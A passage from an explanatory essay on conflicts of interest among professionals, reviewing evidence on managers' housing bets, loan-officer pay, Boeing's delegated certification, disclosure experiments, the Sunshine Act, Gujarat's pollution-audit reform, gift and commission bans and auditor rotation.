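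Managers' home purchases during the boom suggest that they expected their high incomes to last. Their average income at purchase rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006, while the average price stayed at a little over three times income. Bonuses might explain why a manager who expected a crash would still buy a beach house after a good year, but people who expected the good years to end should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. In 2007 and 2008, managers also resold homes bought during the boom faster than the other groups did, partly because of job losses.

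The researchers could not see whether managers had bet against housing in other ways, such as short-selling builders' shares. A bigger limitation is that the purchases reflect managers' views of house prices in general, not of the loans they were packaging. A manager could have thought a pool of loans was terrible and still expected rising prices to prevent losses, because a borrower who cannot pay can sell the house at a profit. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who issued such products called them garbage. Some managers may therefore have been sincerely wrong about house prices while knowingly selling bad loans.

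The managers' optimism may also reflect selection rather than their jobs, and a careful person with no stake could have missed the bubble too.

The pensions of fund company employees offer a similar test. According to Union College's *Mutual funds*, Dvorak and Norbu (2013) examined the funds that mutual fund companies offer their own employees in 401(k) plans, a common American workplace pension. An employee who puts a pension into the company's expensive funds may well believe in them, but that choice is weaker evidence of belief than the Canadian advisers' personal accounts, because an employer decides what its pension plan includes. Choosing an expensive in-house fund is little evidence of an employee's beliefs unless the plan also offers a cheap alternative.

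### When denial spreads between colleagues

Cheng and colleagues mention groupthink as one possible source of the managers' optimism. *Groupthink* (Benabou 2013) models how it could arise among people who each have their own reasons to avoid bad news. In the model, people feel hope or dread about the future, so bad news hurts before any loss occurs. They can face the news and act on it, or ignore it and feel better for a while. One person's denial makes other people more likely to deny the news if it harms them, and less likely if it benefits them.

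Employees can have a motive to ignore a warning about their company's product when their colleagues ignore it. Suppose an employee hears that the main product is unsafe. Believing the warning would let her look for another job in good time, which is worth $5,000 to her. It would also fill her with dread, which is as bad for her as losing a fifth of the money she then expects to lose. If her colleagues also believe the warning, they will fix the product and she will lose $10,000. The dread is then as bad as losing $2,000, less than the $5,000 benefit, so she believes the warning. If they ignore it, the company will keep selling the product and she will lose $50,000. The dread is then as bad as losing $10,000, more than the benefit, so she has a motive to ignore the warning too.

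In other firms, a colleague's denial may help. Overconfident staff at a struggling start-up may work harder and reduce everyone's losses, which makes the truth easier to accept. The model therefore predicts that denial will spread where employees suffer from one another's mistakes and cannot easily escape the consequences, for example because they own shares they are not allowed to sell.

The housing data only loosely support the theory of shared denial. Managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis also did about 7 percentage points worse with their own homes than managers at the firms whose shares did best. Shared denial would produce that pattern, but so would hiring unusually optimistic people.

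### Paying loan officers by the loan

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested whether pay changed what loan officers believed as well as what they approved. They randomly varied how they paid about 200 officers from Indian banks, who typically had ten years' experience. The officers assessed real applications for small business loans of $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which of its borrowers had repaid.

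An officer who cares only about pay should approve a loan when

p × (pay if it is repaid) + (1 − p) × (pay if it defaults) > pay for declining,

where p is the chance of repayment. The table applies this rule to the three main pay schemes, with payments in rupees (20 rupees were worth about 45 cents).

| Pay scheme | Loan repaid | Loan defaults | Loan declined | Approve if p is above | Share approved |
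|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 72% |
| Penalty for bad loans | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% | 69% |
| Bonus for volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | Any value | 84% |

Officers on the volume bonus gave up 20 rupees each time they declined a loan, yet they declined 16 percent of them. But after adjustment for other differences, the bonus raised approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with the baseline.

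Officers also rated each applicant's credit risk on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings did not affect their pay, and the researchers reminded officers that the staff running the experiment would never review the ratings. Cole and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the volume bonus distorted how officers perceived risk. When they adjusted for officers' age, rank and education, the bonus improved the average rating by 0.145 standard deviations, or about 2 points, which was only marginally significant. When they also adjusted for differences between individual loans and officers, the effect fell to 0.006 standard deviations, while the effect on approvals stayed at about 8 percentage points.

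The stricter comparison suggests that officers approved more loans without thinking them any safer. An officer could reasonably take a bonus for every approval as a sign that the bank wanted more loans, so this was not necessarily dishonest. The researchers note that even if the ratings did rise, wishful thinking is only one possible reason. Officers may have put in less effort and missed warning signs, or raised a rating to match their decision to approve the loan.

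The penalty for bad loans made loan officers more careful. When officers had to pay to read extra sections of a file, those facing the penalty bought about one more section per loan than those on baseline pay. Delaying the officers' pay by three months removed that effect.

### Stock options and silence

Employees can also judge a problem correctly and keep quiet about it. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied whether stock options encourage this silence. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price rises. An employee who exposes inflated profits will probably lower the share price, and so the value of their own options.

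The study covered 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to a summary by Posner (2016). During the alleged misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 percent of their shares, compared with 1.62 percent at similar companies. The figure fell to 1.67 percent after the misreporting became public. Accused companies with no whistleblower had granted options on 2.44 percent of their shares, compared with 1.37 percent at those with one.

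Call and colleagues admit that their evidence is circumstantial because they could not observe employees' motives. Sloan agrees in a response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, and finds some of the evidence puzzling. Companies that depend on a rising share price may, for example, grant more options and also have more reason to inflate their profits.

A count of whistleblowers also cannot separate employees who believed the accounts from those who knew about the misreporting and kept quiet. Some may have kept quiet to protect their options, and others because they feared losing their jobs. Many may have known nothing, or trusted the accounts, and options could have encouraged that trust through motivated reasoning.

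### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

In aircraft certification, employees' judgments directly affect public safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether parts of a new airliner's design meet the rules. Unlike most employees, they owe a duty to someone outside the company, but the company still pays them.

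Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated, and its final report, published in September 2020, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39 percent had perceived possible undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

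The survey is good evidence of pressure but provides little evidence about sincere bias. People who feel pressured can still tell their own view from the one their managers want. Those who reported no pressure may have had better managers, or may have agreed with their managers so completely that they had nothing to resist, and a survey about pressure can't distinguish the two groups.

Both silence and honest error may have played a part in the history of MCAS. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. The House committee found that some of the authorised employees knew about this test, but found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, which was consistent with FAA guidance. In 2019, the National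 Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not adequately considered how pilots would react to several alarms at once. An engineer who relied on the FAA guidance could have made that mistake sincerely, though probably not one who knew about the 2012 test and understood what it meant.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and gives those employees FAA advisers to consult. The law also forbids managers to interfere with their work, although protection from managers cannot correct an employee's sincere misjudgment. Boeing also changed who manages these employees. In February 2024, an expert panel created under the law reported that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

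The FAA has continued to delegate work to Boeing. After the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. In September 2025, it allowed Boeing to resume issuing some of the certificates for both models.

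## Disclosure, warnings and training

Regulators often respond to a conflict of interest by allowing the payment but requiring professionals to disclose it to the people who rely on their judgment. A patient who knows that a drug company buys the doctor's lunches can treat the doctor's advice with some suspicion. For this to work, the client has to guess how far the financial interest has shifted the advice and correct by about that much, and the adviser has to give the same advice as before disclosure was required.

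### Coin jars and house prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both conditions with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full results. The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. The estimator saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed its value. A guess within 50 cents of the true value earned the estimator $5, and a guess more than $5 off earned nothing.

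Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Roughly half of these conflicted advisers had their incentive disclosed to the estimator in a note in large bold type below the advice. All advisers also gave a private estimate of each jar's value, with a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy.

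| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Distance between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
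| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Conflicted advisers exaggerated their private estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and by $7.10 with it. Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, and that change was not statistically significant. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more, though both differences narrowly missed significance (p = .052 and .07).

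The estimators' losses came from individual guesses being further from the true values, not from guessing too high on average. People tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice could pull a guess towards the truth, and the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly the true average of $18.16.

A second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, avoided this problem because people judged the houses fairly accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Disclosure raised conflicted advisers' suggestions from about $236,000 to $255,000. This time estimators did discount the advice significantly more, by about $14,000, but the advice had risen by $19,000. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

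Most of the exaggeration in these experiments was deliberate. Advisers in every group privately valued the houses at about $200,000 to $204,000, whatever they told their estimators. In the coin experiment, conflicted advisers' private estimates were a little over $1 higher than those of the other advisers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiments are good evidence that disclosure can make people distort the truth more, but they provide little evidence about an auditor who believes the client's figure.

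### Licence for the adviser, pressure on the client

Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure gives advisers a moral licence. An adviser who would normally hold back out of concern for the client may feel free to exaggerate once the client "has been warned". Advisers may also exaggerate strategically because they expect clients to discount what they hear. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

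In the earlier model of an adviser valuing a share, a moral licence lowers k, the harm to self-image from straying from an honest estimate. This matters most where standards are loose. Suppose the honest estimate is $14, b/k is $2, and disclosure halves k. If the adviser can defend any value up to $17, the report rises from $16 to the $17 limit. If the limit is $15, the report is already there and doesn't change.

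Clients find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In an experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. The suggestions pulled the students' answers towards them, and the warnings had no significant effect.

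Disclosure can also put social pressure on the client. A patient who learns of a doctor's fee may worry that turning down the treatment will seem to accuse the doctor of bias. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments on this worry. In one, a man on a ferry offered passengers a choice of payment for completing a survey, either $5 or a lottery worth less on average. Eight percent chose the lottery when he gave no advice, and 20 percent when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42 percent did, although they trusted him less.

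The same three researchers had found a similar effect in 2013, when clients chose between two dice lotteries. Advisers mostly recommended the worse one, which paid them. Disclosure raised the share of clients who followed the advice from 52 to 81 percent. In a later version, 84 percent followed it when the adviser made the disclosure, but only 52 percent did when the same information came from a third party. In another, the share fell from 88 to 50 percent when clients could change their minds after the adviser had left.

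Disclosure's effect on advisers has held up better than its effect on clients. FORRT's replication atlas lists one replication of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, by Sah in 2019, and classes it as successful. Disclosure again made advice on house prices more biased, but Sah found little or no evidence that it made clients' estimates higher or less accurate. When she pooled her data with the original study's, clients did earn less under disclosure.

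### When disclosure makes advisers more careful

Other experiments have found the opposite. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews the main ones. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice.

Sah (2019) argues in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* that disclosure reminds advisers of what their profession expects. Ordinary participants playing financial advisers tended to become more biased when they disclosed a conflict, because they saw finance as self-interested, while those playing doctors tended to become less biased. Disclosure also typically reduced bias among real financial and medical advisers, whose professional norms often put clients first.

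Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range for the true value, and many recommended a figure outside it, so feedback exposed them. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to lose money if the client chose to penalize them. Some of Sah's medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient. In the coin experiment, by contrast, the range was so wide that an adviser who suggested $24 could plausibly have believed that figure.

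Cain helped to run the coin experiment, so he has a stake in this dispute, but the objection is good. Disclosure seems to deter advisers when clients can recognise and penalise bad advice. It is more likely to backfire when advisers can plausibly deny any bias and see self-interest as normal. But Cain's advisers mostly knew they were exaggerating, so neither side's experiments show well how disclosure affects advisers who believe what they say. A reminder to put patients first may have little effect on a physician who already thinks the promoted drug is best for patients.

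In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They argue that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### What public payment records changed

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, which led to the Open Payments database, was meant partly to inform patients. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients* (BMJ Open, 2019), surveyed 2,180 American adults around the time the database went online in September 2014 and again two years later. In the second survey, only about 3 percent knew whether their own doctor had received industry payments, no more than in the first. Yet earlier research had found that 65 percent of patients saw a doctor who had received a payment in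 the previous year.

Thirteen percent knew that the payment information was public. Awareness in the newly covered states rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to three states that had already published such payments. But most of that difference came from a 6.7-point fall in those three states, and awareness in the newly covered states rose by only 3.2 points.

Sending the information directly to patients informs them better. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) sent randomly chosen patients at the Cleveland Clinic a letter about their physician's financial ties before an appointment. In the trial of roughly 1,900 patients, 57 percent of those in the letter group knew about the ties afterwards, but the group trusted their physicians as much as other patients did and kept as many appointments. A 2019 trial also found that disclosing authors' conflicts of interest did not change journal reviewers'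 recommendations, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

Publicity about payments may also hurt physicians who take no money. Relias Media reports that Kanter and her co-authors found that trust in physicians in general declined. People who hear that many doctors take payments, but never look up their own doctor, cannot tell which doctors to distrust.

Physicians may respond to disclosure more than patients do. Massachusetts introduced a disclosure law in 2009, and *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared prescriptions there with those in other states, using data on 5,730 physicians and 262 drugs. Brand-name prescribing fell in Massachusetts. The fall began before the state released any data, so patients could not have caused it, and some physicians had probably changed their habits to avoid looking biased. *Let the Sunshine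 In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared counties on either side of the state's borders and also found fewer prescriptions in Massachusetts for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics.

The evidence for disclosure is weaker than these results suggest, because Massachusetts restricted some gifts and meals at the same time. It is also unclear which physicians changed their prescribing. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* describes a version of Chao and Larkin's study in which prescriptions fell by about 4 percent but physicians who received the most payments did not change. The published abstract attributes the fall mainly to heavy prescribers of brand-name drugs. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest*, a recent review, cites an analysis of earlier state databases that found very little switching to generics.

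Publishing companies' payments to physicians seems to discourage small payments more than large ones. In *Mandatory Disclosure*, Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2019) studied $316 million that 12 companies had paid to 316,622 physicians. Most of these payments became public through legal settlements. In states that published payments, physicians who took less than $100 received less than similar physicians elsewhere, while those who took more than $100 received more. States that collected similar information but kept it confidential looked no different from states with no disclosure law.

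The researchers suggest that physicians dislike appearing on a public list and want more money to make up for it. A company would then stop paying physicians who bring in few sales and pay more to those who bring in many. If a physician wants an extra $50 to make up for the embarrassment, a $16 lunch is no longer attractive, but a company that expects large sales from a speaker can easily add $50 to the fee.

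Evidence on the national disclosure law is mixed. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) found that fewer physicians received meals from four large companies after the law took effect, but found no clear change in travel payments in its main analysis. Each main comparison used only 16 yearly observations. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) found no significant average change in payments for diabetes drugs when the data went online, and payments to heavy prescribers may have risen.

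In 2021 the law expanded to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other prescribers. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, found that the generic share of these groups' prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to physicians', an increase they considered too small to matter clinically. Generics already made up about 85 percent of prescriptions, so there was little room for improvement.

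When public records help, they probably do so by leading some physicians to refuse payments. This can prevent even unconscious bias, because a physician who declines a sales lunch doesn't hear the pitch given there.

### Warning people about their own bias

Professionals who know how bias works may still fail to correct for it because of the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias in other people more readily than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross named it in 2002. In one of their studies, people who had rated themselves better than average read about the tendency to do so, and most still insisted that their ratings were accurate. The trainee physicians who thought promotions influenced their colleagues but not themselves showed the same pattern. People tend to look for bias in themselves by examining their motives, and someone whose bias is unconscious finds only good ones. Even Moore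 and colleagues' agents, who admitted to some bias, underestimated it.

Babcock and Loewenstein's 1997 review describes attempts to correct the bias in the Texas injury case. In one, participants read an explanation of self-serving bias and took a short test of whether they understood it. This did not bring the two sides' predictions closer together or help them settle. Participants became better at predicting what their opponents would say but did not revise their own estimates. They apparently thought the bias affected only the other side. Writing an essay arguing the opponent's case did not help either, and if anything widened the gap.

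Having people list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In *Creating Convergence*, the predictions of pairs who did this differed by $4,674 on average, about a fifth of the gap among the other pairs. Only 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. People given an abstract warning still have to decide whether it applies to them, whereas people doing this exercise have to return to the evidence that their role had led them to neglect. This fits the finding that debaters mostly search for arguments on their own side.

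The result comes from a small group of students, who bargained soon after making their lists. An auditor required every year to list the best reasons for rejecting a client's accounts might learn to do so without thinking. The exercise also relies on people wanting an accurate answer, so it offers little protection against someone who distorts the truth on purpose.

Professional training that consists mainly of reminders has a similar weakness. A reminder did not help Spamann's law students, and the forensic experts studied by Murrie and colleagues favoured their own side despite recent training. Ethics courses often present a conflict of interest as a temptation to do something one knows is wrong. Cain and Banker think this misdescribes most physicians. A course in which students work through practice cases and use the evidence to argue against their own first verdict would address sincere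 bias more directly than a lecture on integrity.

Self-interest can also affect how professionals judge rules for their own profession. Sharek, Schoen and Loewenstein (2012) asked physicians and financial planners to evaluate policies on conflicts of interest, and both groups were less favourable to a policy when it applied to their own profession. This may be bias, but physicians also know more than financial planners about the practical drawbacks of restricting drug representatives. But many of the Spanish auditors that Quick and colleagues surveyed supported stricter liability for themselves.

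The people who review disclosures may have interests too. Bruton and Sacco argue in *What's It To Me?* that disclosure protects science less than people generally acknowledge. Under the rules of the main American research funders, officials at the scientist's institution decide how to manage a disclosed conflict, and that institution may want a company's money as much as the scientist does.

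## Bans, rotation, firewalls and changing who pays

Disclosure leaves a conflict of interest in place and relies on clients to adjust for it. Structural remedies change the arrangement, for example by banning a payment or having someone else choose and pay the professional. The best evidence for such a remedy comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution.

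### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, most of them textile factories.

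The system already had safeguards when the experiment began in 2009. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

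The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who pays the auditor | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Unannounced repeat measurements | None expected | 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

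Staff from engineering colleges carried out the repeat measurements, called back-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, the researchers used the back-checks to set auditors' pay. For each pollutant they calculated

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-checks,

and combined the gaps into one score for each auditor. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

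Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles such as dust and soot, but back-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks, so auditors seem to have picked figures that would pass a plant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

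Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit when they worked under the reformed system. Because this compares reports from the same firms, more honest firms joining the scheme could not have caused the difference.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed audits. The drop came mostly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her co-authors belong, gives a 28 percent reduction in air and water pollutants together and does not separate the two. The 0.21 figure also depends on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent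 of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Honest audits put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found readings less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70 percent when readings were more than ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but their estimate omits some of what plants spent to reduce pollution.

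### Which parts of the reform mattered

Every plant in the treatment group got all of the reforms, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The reforms probably also depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients unless auditors were assigned at random.

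The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the result, because doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, and the fee rose by only 21,000. There is better evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. That comparison was not randomised, and it assumes that nothing else changed at those plants then. Back-checks may also have had a separate effect, because auditors who had recently had one reported more accurately at ordinary plants, though not at reformed ones.

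Duflo and colleagues present the experiment partly as a test of the claim by Bazerman, Loewenstein and their co-authors that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are closely involved with a client. The experiment is a better test of whether incentives can stop deliberate falsehood, because an auditor who never measured the smoke knows that the reading is invented, while an accountant who accepts a generous valuation may believe it. Many accounting estimates also cannot be back-checked, because nobody can measure the true value of an asset that rarely trades. Random assignment and pooled pay could still reduce sincere bias, since they remove both the client's power to dismiss the auditor and the auditor's sense of working for the client. The rise in Standard & Poor's ratings after bond issuers began to pay for them suggests that who pays also matters in work that relies on judgment.

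Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015, with software that assigns auditors at random. In August 2025, India issued national rules that also require random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for letting a government officer's report override the auditor's when the two conflict, and for not requiring anyone to publish the audits. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs a pooled fund so companies do not pay their auditors directly. By Duflo and colleagues' reasoning, random assignment may achieve little if the fee is too low to cover an honest audit. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting the agency to certify auditors and monitor their work.

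### Limits on drug company visits and gifts

A ban on gifts or sales visits removes the conflict without replacing the person who makes the judgment. Between 2006 and 2012, many American teaching hospitals restricted visits by drug company representatives. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) used 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes to compare 2,126 physicians at 19 of these hospitals with 24,593 similar physicians who faced no such limits.

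Before the limits, the average promoted drug had 19.3 percent of the prescriptions in its class. The limits lowered that share by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a fall of about 9 percent. Unpromoted drugs gained 0.84 percentage points from an average of 14.2 percent. The effect was significant in six of the eight drug classes.

The details of the policies seem to matter. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that restricted gifts, limited representatives' access and set out how they would enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight with weaker policies. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. But hospitals chose their own policies, and those that wrote strict ones may also have taught their physicians more about drug marketing or encouraged cheaper drugs.

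Opioid prescribing shows a similar pattern. The systematic review *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* describes Eisenberg and colleagues' 2020 study of American teaching hospitals. Total opioid prescribing was 8.8 percent lower at hospitals that combined limits on gifts, speaking fees and sales visits with a disclosure requirement. A ban on sales visits alone was associated with a 4.7 percent fall, but this was only marginally significant.

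Estimates of the effects of state laws are much larger. A study by King and Bearman, described in Lexchin (2026), used 189 million prescriptions for psychiatric drugs to examine the spread of four new and expensive ones. The four drugs' market shares were 39 to 83 percent lower in states that banned gifts. Disclosure laws had a significantly smaller effect. Some of the difference from Larkin and colleagues' study may arise because new drugs probably depend more on promotion than the established ones that many physicians in that study already prescribed. The states that passed gift bans may also have had more sceptical physicians already.

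Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025) report in *From symbolism to substance* that the Massachusetts law, which combined disclosure with a gift ban and fines, reduced drug companies' travel payments to physicians by 44 percent. They inferred this from Maryland, which they chose as a comparable state. After the national disclosure law took effect in both states, travel payments fell in Maryland relative to Massachusetts, which suggested to them that Massachusetts had already achieved a similar reduction. They compared only these two states over four years, and found no such difference for meals.

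Restrictions during training may have lasting effects. Lexchin describes two studies of physicians whose medical schools or psychiatric training programmes had restricted trainees' contact with drug companies. In one study, these physicians later prescribed less of two out of three newly marketed psychiatric drugs. In the other, they prescribed less of the heavily promoted antidepressants. In a Canadian study, physicians who had faced restrictions as trainees met sales representatives as often as other physicians did, but found the representatives' information less useful. Learning to work without sales visits may have made them more sceptical, though sceptical students may also have preferred programmes with strict rules.

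The main drawback is that physicians may hear about useful new drugs later. The review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* found that new medicines spread more slowly where hospitals or states restricted marketing. This delay can hurt patients if the drug is a real advance rather than an expensive version of an old one. In an editorial quoted by Psychiatric News (2017), DeJong and Dudley warn against ending sales visits without replacing the education they provide. One small practice in Oregon dealt with this by finding sources of information outside the industry and holding its own monthly staff lunch.

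### Commission bans and fiduciary duties

Several countries have stopped fund companies from paying financial advisers. At the end of 2012, Britain banned commissions on most investments sold with advice, and bans in the Netherlands and Australia took effect in 2013. The Dutch ban also covered mortgages and life insurance. Australia exempted life insurance and let many older commissions continue until 2021. Canada has kept most commissions, but its regulators banned the sale of new back-end load funds in 2022.

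The British ban on commissions seems to have reduced biased sales and lowered costs. Europe Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the ban for the regulator in 2014, found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell. Product charges fell by at least as much as the old commissions, although some clients paid more for advice. The ban applied across the country at once, so the consultancy had no comparison group of British advisers who still earned these commissions.

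The bans may also have made advice harder to get for people with little money. If a consultation costs an adviser £500, covering that cost takes 0.25 percent of the savings of a client with £200,000, but 10 percent for a client with £5,000. Commissions partly hid this problem because advisers could use earnings from large accounts to cover the cost of small ones. Several large British banks stopped advising ordinary customers around the time of the ban. Regulators later designed a cheaper service called targeted support, planned for April 2026, which lets firms make suggestions to groups of customers in similar circumstances.

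The number of Australian advisers fell from about 28,000 in early 2019 to about 16,000 four years later. New education requirements and the withdrawal of the big banks contributed to the fall, which came well after the main ban, so it would be wrong to attribute most of it to the loss of commissions.

A ban on commissions should reduce conscious bias quickly and sincere bias more slowly. It would leave Canadian advisers little reason to move clients into a new fund in the month a penalty expired. But the advisers who had left the industry still kept nearly all their own money in actively managed funds, so colleagues who shared their beliefs would probably keep recommending such funds even without a commission.

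American regulators have mostly left commissions in place and tried to raise the standard of advice. A fiduciary duty requires an adviser to put the client's interests first. In 2016, the Department of Labor extended this duty to more advice about retirement savings. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied variable annuities, a retirement product whose expensive versions usually earned brokers more. Sales of those versions fell by 52 percent after the department proposed the rule. They estimated that investors were better off overall, although sellers also faced possible lawsuits on a large scale and may have avoided some products that suited a few clients.

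A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018. The department issued another in 2024, but two federal courts in Texas suspended it before it took effect. Since 2020, a separate Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule has required brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary investors when recommending investments, though it still lets them earn commissions.

### Rotating auditors and limiting their other work

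Most auditing reforms still let the client hire the auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred American auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, though they can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The European Union bans a list of services and, since 2016, has capped most others at 70 percent of the average audit fee. These limits remove one reason to please the client, but consulting fees are only weakly linked to poor accounts, so the effect is probably small.

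Rotation limits how long an auditor can depend on one client. In the earlier example, the auditor lost $200,000 on the first audit and made $100,000 on each later one. If the client were likely to stay another 20 years, losing it would cost the auditor about $2 million in future profit. Under a ten-year limit, an auditor who has just finished the eighth audit has only $200,000 left to lose. But each new auditor must pay the starting cost again. With a three-year limit, like the one in Gujarat, the auditor would only break even, so fees would have to rise.

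American law requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years but lets the firm stay indefinitely. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found no clear change in the number of misstatements after a change of partner, but companies discovered more past errors that needed correcting. A new partner has less reason to defend old decisions, which could interrupt the gradual slide into dishonesty that Moore and colleagues describe. But the new partner still works for the same firm and the same client.

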